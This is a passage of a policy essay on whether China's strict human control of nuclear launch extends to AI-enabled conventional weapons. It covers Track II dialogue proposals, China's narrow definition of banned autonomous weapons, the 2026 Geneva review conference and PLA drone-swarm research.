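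According to China Brief, Ding and Jiang expected American advances to lead China to make its nuclear forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences. China has reacted this way before. A Chinese contributor to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* recalls that China at first kept the number of its missiles secret so that an enemy could not be sure of destroying them all. As American detection improved, this secrecy was no longer enough, and China developed mobile and submarine-launched missiles.

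A third option is to build more missiles. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers and the United States could destroy 90 of them in a first strike, leaving ten. If AI raised the share destroyed to 95%, only five would survive, and China would need 200 launchers to get back to ten. This helps explain Buckley's suggestion that fear of American AI could make Beijing less willing to limit its arsenal. More launchers would help much less if the United States could locate nearly all of them at once, for example with constant radar coverage from space.

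China is building silos and early-warning satellites, testing submarine missiles and enlarging its stockpile. Mobile missiles lose some of their advantage if AI gets good at finding them, and fear of this probably makes launch on warning more attractive to China over time. It does not make automatic launch much more attractive, because a Chinese leader who worries that an enemy is feeding false data to his computers has a strong reason not to let them launch missiles.

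Yuan also found that Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability can survive AI. They expect nuclear powers to protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and keeping spares. This view is calmer than the one in Buckley's review. The two surveys may have covered different authors, and military researchers, whose job is to plan for the worst, may be more worried than civilian scholars.

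### What Chinese experts tell American ones

Chinese and American specialists have discussed these questions face to face since October 2019, in a dialogue run by the Tsinghua centre and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026. The dialogue is "Track II", meaning that the participants do not represent their governments. David Edelman, an American who has taken part for seven years, explains in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the format gives governments "total deniability". A Chinese participant can therefore suggest an idea that Beijing might consider, and Beijing can drop it without embarrassment.

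The American and Chinese sides wrote parallel lists of definitions so that each would know what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. The lists do not commit either side to a common meaning, and in 2026 Chinese and American experts still had no shared definition of human control.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University each made an argument in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its most important infrastructure. She worries that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the victim would not know whether anyone had ordered the attack.

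Jiang made three proposals, as AsiaOne reports:

- Both countries should rule out letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and should protect infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.
- They should agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy.
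- Their armed forces should have a hotline for AI incidents, because two automated cyber systems could escalate faster than people could step in.

The first proposal goes further than Lima, because it would also cover cyberattacks on nuclear command. Such a limit would suit China, which is more worried than the United States about losing its ability to retaliate. China would also give up less than the United States, though that doesn't make the proposal a bad idea. The second could disadvantage Beijing more, since a precise definition would make its own practice easier to criticize.

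Chinese participants are more guarded about what happens before a launch decision. Jiang's limits would still allow AI to assess a warning or recommend a response. Sun suggests examining the nuclear system step by step to identify the risks, asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control, and extending that principle to other powerful strategic weapons. But he advises both governments to build on principles they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", and he expects little openness about nuclear forces in the near term.

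A practical problem with the hotline is that Chinese officials may not answer it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that they refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States in February 2023. She thinks nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days. Central control, which stops a Chinese officer from launching a missile on his own, may therefore also stop him from telling an American that an alarm is false.

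Qi's version of the hotline might work better because its users would only exchange basic facts, without trying to settle the crisis or assign blame. They would report when the incident happened, what it affected, how sure they were about the cause, whether someone might have faked the evidence, and what they were doing to contain it. Duty officers could perhaps send such a message under rules their leaders had approved beforehand.

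Neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the Biden administration's one official AI meeting with China "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Some people doubt that any agreement could keep up with AI, but Perry World House thinks this objection is overstated. It argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so rules agreed now would still apply to systems in development.

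### How much published writing can show

Chinese authors write for readers who can affect their careers and for foreign governments they may want to influence. An essay in English for a joint project with Brookings is partly an attempt to persuade Americans. An article in a PLA journal about the threat from American AI may also be an argument for a bigger budget. They may still be sincere, but how much they write about a danger is a poor measure of how seriously the CMC takes it.

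Access to Chinese sources has tightened, making it even harder to interpret a lack of published writing on a topic. The lack of published support for automatic retaliation is only weak evidence that nobody is considering it, since work on such a system would probably be secret, as Perimeter was. Changes over time are also hard to judge, because a topic may disappear from journals when researchers lose interest or when it becomes important enough to classify. China Brief acknowledges that analysis of this kind has "limited predictive power".

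Technical papers are more informative than statements in favour of human control. Such a statement takes little effort and carries no risk, especially since Xi endorsed the principle in Lima in 2024. A paper on how to merge radar and satellite data takes months of work, and somebody probably paid for it because they wanted the system. Such papers are fairly good evidence that China wants AI in warning and assessment. They cannot show what Xi would see on his screen during an attack, or whether anyone would be allowed to tell him that the computer was wrong.

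## Whether nuclear caution extends to conventional weapons

A drone that picks its own targets does not need a warhead from a tunnel in Shaanxi or a launch order from the CMC. The physical safeguards around China's nuclear weapons do nothing to restrain it, so any restraint would have to come from what China's leaders want. The argument that they would be cautious here too runs like this:

1. Beijing reserves nuclear launch for a few people and stores most warheads away from their missiles, although this makes retaliation less certain.
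2. Its leaders accept that cost because they fear losing control over the use of force.
3. A machine that chooses what to attack also takes control away from them.
4. They will therefore be slow to let machines decide in a conventional war.

The first step is well supported. The second goes further than the evidence, which fits a fear of losing control over nuclear weapons specifically just as well as a fear about force in general. The third is doubtful because a pilot or a sergeant, not Xi, chooses which truck a drone attacks, and a leader who distrusts his officers may not mind taking that choice away from them.

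If China's nuclear caution extends to conventional weapons, China should favour a broad ban on autonomous weapons, and the PLA should buy weapons that require a person to approve each attack. There is much better public evidence about China's position on a ban than about the weapons the PLA buys.

### The ban China proposes

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. China has supported restraint there for years. At the convention's 2021 review conference, China's ambassador, Li Song, urged countries, "especially great powers", to hold back in developing AI weapons, the South China Morning Post reported. In a 2024 statement to the UN, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that relevant weapon systems "should remain under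 human control".

China's definition of what to ban is much narrower than these statements suggest. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and the rest, which they should regulate. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, lists the five traits of an unacceptable weapon in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026):

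- It is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, so nobody can intervene.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that people do not control.

The ban applies only to weapons that have all five traits. The table shows which of these traits some hypothetical weapons have. The last weapon is a nuclear system, which the convention does not cover but which is included for comparison.

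| Weapon | Can someone stop it? | Would China's definition ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone swarm that chooses its own targets and has an abort button | Yes | No |
| An attack drone that has lost its radio link and keeps hunting for tanks | No | No, because it attacks only tanks and does not evolve |
| A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles | Yes | No |
| Automatic nuclear retaliation that a surviving headquarters can halt | Yes | No |

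The requirement about termination makes the banned category much narrower, because an engineer can take almost any weapon out of it by adding a way to switch the weapon off, even if nobody would have time to use it. Suppose a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour spots a vehicle 500 metres away and attacks. Its operator would have 18 seconds to notice the attack, see that the target was wrong and switch the drone off.

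The requirement about indiscriminate effects makes the ban nearly redundant, because the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A weapon that could only attack indiscriminately would be unlawful even without a new treaty.

Weapons not covered by the ban would still need what China calls "appropriate" human involvement. Mako thinks that in practice this is closer to having a person "on the loop", who can stop the machine, than one who must approve each target. American policy is similarly flexible, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

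China's nuclear rules are much stricter than the definition it offers for conventional weapons, under which a machine could attack unless somebody stopped it. A nuclear missile unit may not fire until the CMC gives a formal order, so the leadership can prevent a launch by doing nothing. This difference is the clearest evidence against inferring that China's nuclear caution extends to conventional weapons, because the same government has put both standards in writing.

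The definition could be partly a bargaining position. A country that wants the United States and Russia to accept some ban might start with one that would restrict them little. But the Lieber Institute article reports that China kept the same threshold through the 2025 sessions, and Mako notes that this threshold would allow many weapons that China is developing.

### China's position in November 2026

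China has supported a treaty in principle but attached conditions. In October 2025 its delegation told a UN committee that it favoured negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025). It said states should first agree on how to characterize the weapons and what the rules would cover. Any country that disliked the definitions could therefore delay the negotiations. A few days later 156 states backed a resolution calling for the groundwork to be finished before the 2026 review conference. China abstained, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

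The preparations went better than many had expected. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for an instrument but did not decide whether the instrument would be binding, the group's chair told the United Nations (2026). China therefore did not block the text. At a preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate supported new rules for emerging technologies and hoped for a "commonly acceptable plan of work", according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). New Zealand and Austria went further there and asked for negotiations to begin.

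The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) had reported in October that the earlier draft, by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, set aside 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years.

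Negotiators weakened the text through the last night. At about two in the morning, it called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. States adopted that version on 21 November. It allows two years for the work and leaves open whether the result will be binding. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules.

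China was apparently on the other side of that argument. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, lists China among the countries that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. It applies the same phrase to European states in general, although Britain, France and Germany wanted a non-binding agreement. The listing therefore shows that China did not lead the resistance, but not that it wanted a binding ban that week.

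China also risked very little by supporting a protocol, because Russia was going to object anyway and consensus would have let China block any later text that restricted its own weapons. China would have taken a bigger risk by proposing a definition that covered something the PLA wants. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, said the next two years should settle which weapons international law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). China proposed the same division in 2022, so its delegates can now argue for their five traits inside the new process. If they drop the requirement that a forbidden weapon be one nobody can stop, that will be better evidence of restraint than anything they said in November.

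According to the Reuters report in Military Times (2026), the conference overlapped with Xi's meeting with Trump in Shenzhen, after which the American Treasury secretary described an understanding that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI. The text that states adopted in Geneva contains no similar statement.

### What Chinese weapons decide for themselves

Chinese companies and universities have reason to exaggerate how autonomous their products are, because autonomy helps them win contracts and research money. State television also has reason to exaggerate it when it wants to impress Taiwan or the United States. The PLA does not publish its rules on who must approve an attack. Three examples from 2025 and 2026 show how much the public evidence establishes.

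**Planning software.** In October 2025 Reuters published *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, a review of hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. It cites researchers at Xi'an Technological University, who said their system, built on a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners.

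This claim covers only the software's speed, not the quality of its plans, and a university's test does not show that any PLA headquarters uses the system. As described, the software is decision support, because a commander would still choose a plan. But he could not read 10,000 scenarios, so the software would select the few that he saw. In a large strike, it might therefore influence the choice of targets more than the officer who signed the order.

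Reuters also described an uncrewed vehicle from Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, that uses DeepSeek's model and can carry out support missions at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Driving itself is a form of autonomy, but it does not involve deciding to use force. Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents had been built.

In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a drone swarm system from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones. The drones reportedly divide up tasks such as scouting and attack among themselves and can keep working when jamming cuts their links.

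Film of drones taking off and flying together shows that they can launch and coordinate, but not whether they would attack without permission. If each of 200 drones found a possible target once every ten minutes, the soldier approving attacks would get 20 requests a minute, or one every three seconds. Nobody could check targets properly at that rate. If only 20 drones carried explosives and the rest were scouts or decoys, he would have 30 seconds for each request, which might be enough.

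So either most of the swarm does not attack, or the soldier approves targets in groups, or the drones choose targets themselves. Jamming makes the last option more attractive, because a drone that has lost its link cannot receive a soldier's approval. The CCTV claim therefore suggests that the PLA wants weapons that can attack without a person approving each target, but it does not show that the PLA has them.

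*The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that engineers at Beihang University in Beijing had studied how hawks select their prey and trained defending drones to pick out the most vulnerable attacker. They trained the attacking drones to dodge like doves. In a test of five against five, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds.

The machines chose the targets, and no person could have approved five separate attacks in that time. But the test was apparently a simulation in which the software did not have to cope with bad weather, dirty cameras or civilian aircraft. It does not show whether the PLA would let the algorithm fire at a real aircraft, and shooting down other drones is among the least controversial uses for it.

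None of these examples proves that China has fielded a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, armed drones that strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread. But researchers at a PLA university and at one of China's main aerospace universities are working on swarms whose chief advantage would disappear if a person had to approve every attack. This research suggests that China's leaders have no general objection to machines choosing targets.

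### Three levels of decision

A government can control nuclear launch strictly and drones loosely without contradicting itself, because the two decisions differ in almost every way that matters to a leader. The entries below are rough judgments for a war over Taiwan.

| | Nuclear launch | Large conventional strike | Single engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The survival of the country | A wider war, possibly a nuclear one | Usually one vehicle, aircraft or ship |
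| Time available | Minutes under launch on warning, days if enough missiles would survive an attack | Usually hours or days | Seconds or minutes |
| Reversibility | None | Leaders can cancel later waves but cannot recall missiles | Commanders can withdraw a faulty weapon after a mistake |
| Political risk to the leadership | Extreme | High | Low in war, sometimes high in peacetime |

The most obvious difference is the time available to decide. A supersonic missile skimming the sea at 900 metres a second might come over a ship's horizon 30 kilometres away and hit about 33 seconds later. Many navies, including China's, have guns that can track and fire at such missiles automatically, because a crew might not have time to discuss each one. China's nuclear forces face that kind of pressure only if its leaders choose to launch on warning. Under a policy of retaliation they can wait, so keeping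 a person in charge is much less of a disadvantage.

Commanders can also learn from small mistakes. If drones picked the wrong target in 1% of their attacks, 1,000 attacks would produce about ten errors. Officers could compare that with the record of human crews, change the software or ground the drones. Nobody can measure an automatic nuclear system's error rate by using it 1,000 times.

Xi also gives up less control by automating decisions at the lowest level. He already leaves individual engagements to thousands of people he has never met. Replacing some of them with software changes the source of mistakes but takes no decision away from him. It might give him more control, because a drone that stays inside a programmed area is easier to restrain than an ambitious pilot.

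Peacetime is an important exception. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, and China held the American crew for 11 days. One pilot's flying had become a problem for the leaders of both countries. A drone that fired on an American ship in the Taiwan Strait could cause a much more serious crisis. Beijing therefore has good reason to require approval for even a single shot in peacetime and to relax the rule once a war starts. If it does, outsiders could learn little from a weapon's peacetime settings about how China would use it in a war.

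Large conventional strikes are the hardest case. The CMC would almost certainly decide whether to start one, since the attack could bring the United States into the war. Once war began, regional commanders could direct the conventional missile units, and software could pick the targets and set the timing. Beijing would then have much less control over the strikes than it had over the decision to begin them. Software could cause serious trouble even while following its instructions. If it were set to destroy enemy radars, for example, it might strike one that the United States relies on for warning of nuclear attack, and Washington could take the strike as the start of a nuclear war.

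### How much the nuclear record reveals

The best case that China's nuclear caution extends to conventional weapons is that its leaders have for decades accepted the risks of storing warheads apart from missiles, which suggests that control matters a great deal to them. The Party demands control of the whole PLA, not only the missile brigades that might receive warheads, and Chinese leaders have also kept strict control of their non-nuclear strategic weapons. The faulty silo lids also give Xi a reason to have a drone's software tested for years before he trusts it.

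A conventional strike that goes wrong could lead to nuclear use, so a leader who is careful about nuclear war has to be careful about some conventional weapons too. This applies most clearly to the DF-26, whose nuclear and conventional warheads are interchangeable.

There are reasons to doubt that China's nuclear caution extends to conventional weapons. Beijing controls its nuclear weapons tightly but lets regional commanders direct conventional missiles, so there is little reason to think its nuclear caution would stop it from leaving conventional strikes to machines. Its reasons for storing warheads centrally also apply poorly to drones, because one stolen or misused nuclear weapon could kill hundreds of thousands of people, far more than an attack drone could.

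China's caution about nuclear launch is weak evidence of what it will do with drones, because such caution seems to be common among nuclear powers whatever their policy on drones. Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, yet Bot Mutiny lists both among the states that resisted a binding law on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The United States says it will keep a human in the loop in all nuclear cases, and it also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

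China's nuclear record is very weak evidence of how much autonomy it would allow in single engagements. Its narrow definition of a banned weapon and its research on swarms are much better evidence, and both suggest that Beijing would accept a good deal of autonomy in a war. The nuclear record is more informative about the decision to begin a large strike, because that decision carries some of the same dangers and belongs to the same few people. It is less useful for predicting how much of the strike they would leave to software after giving the order.
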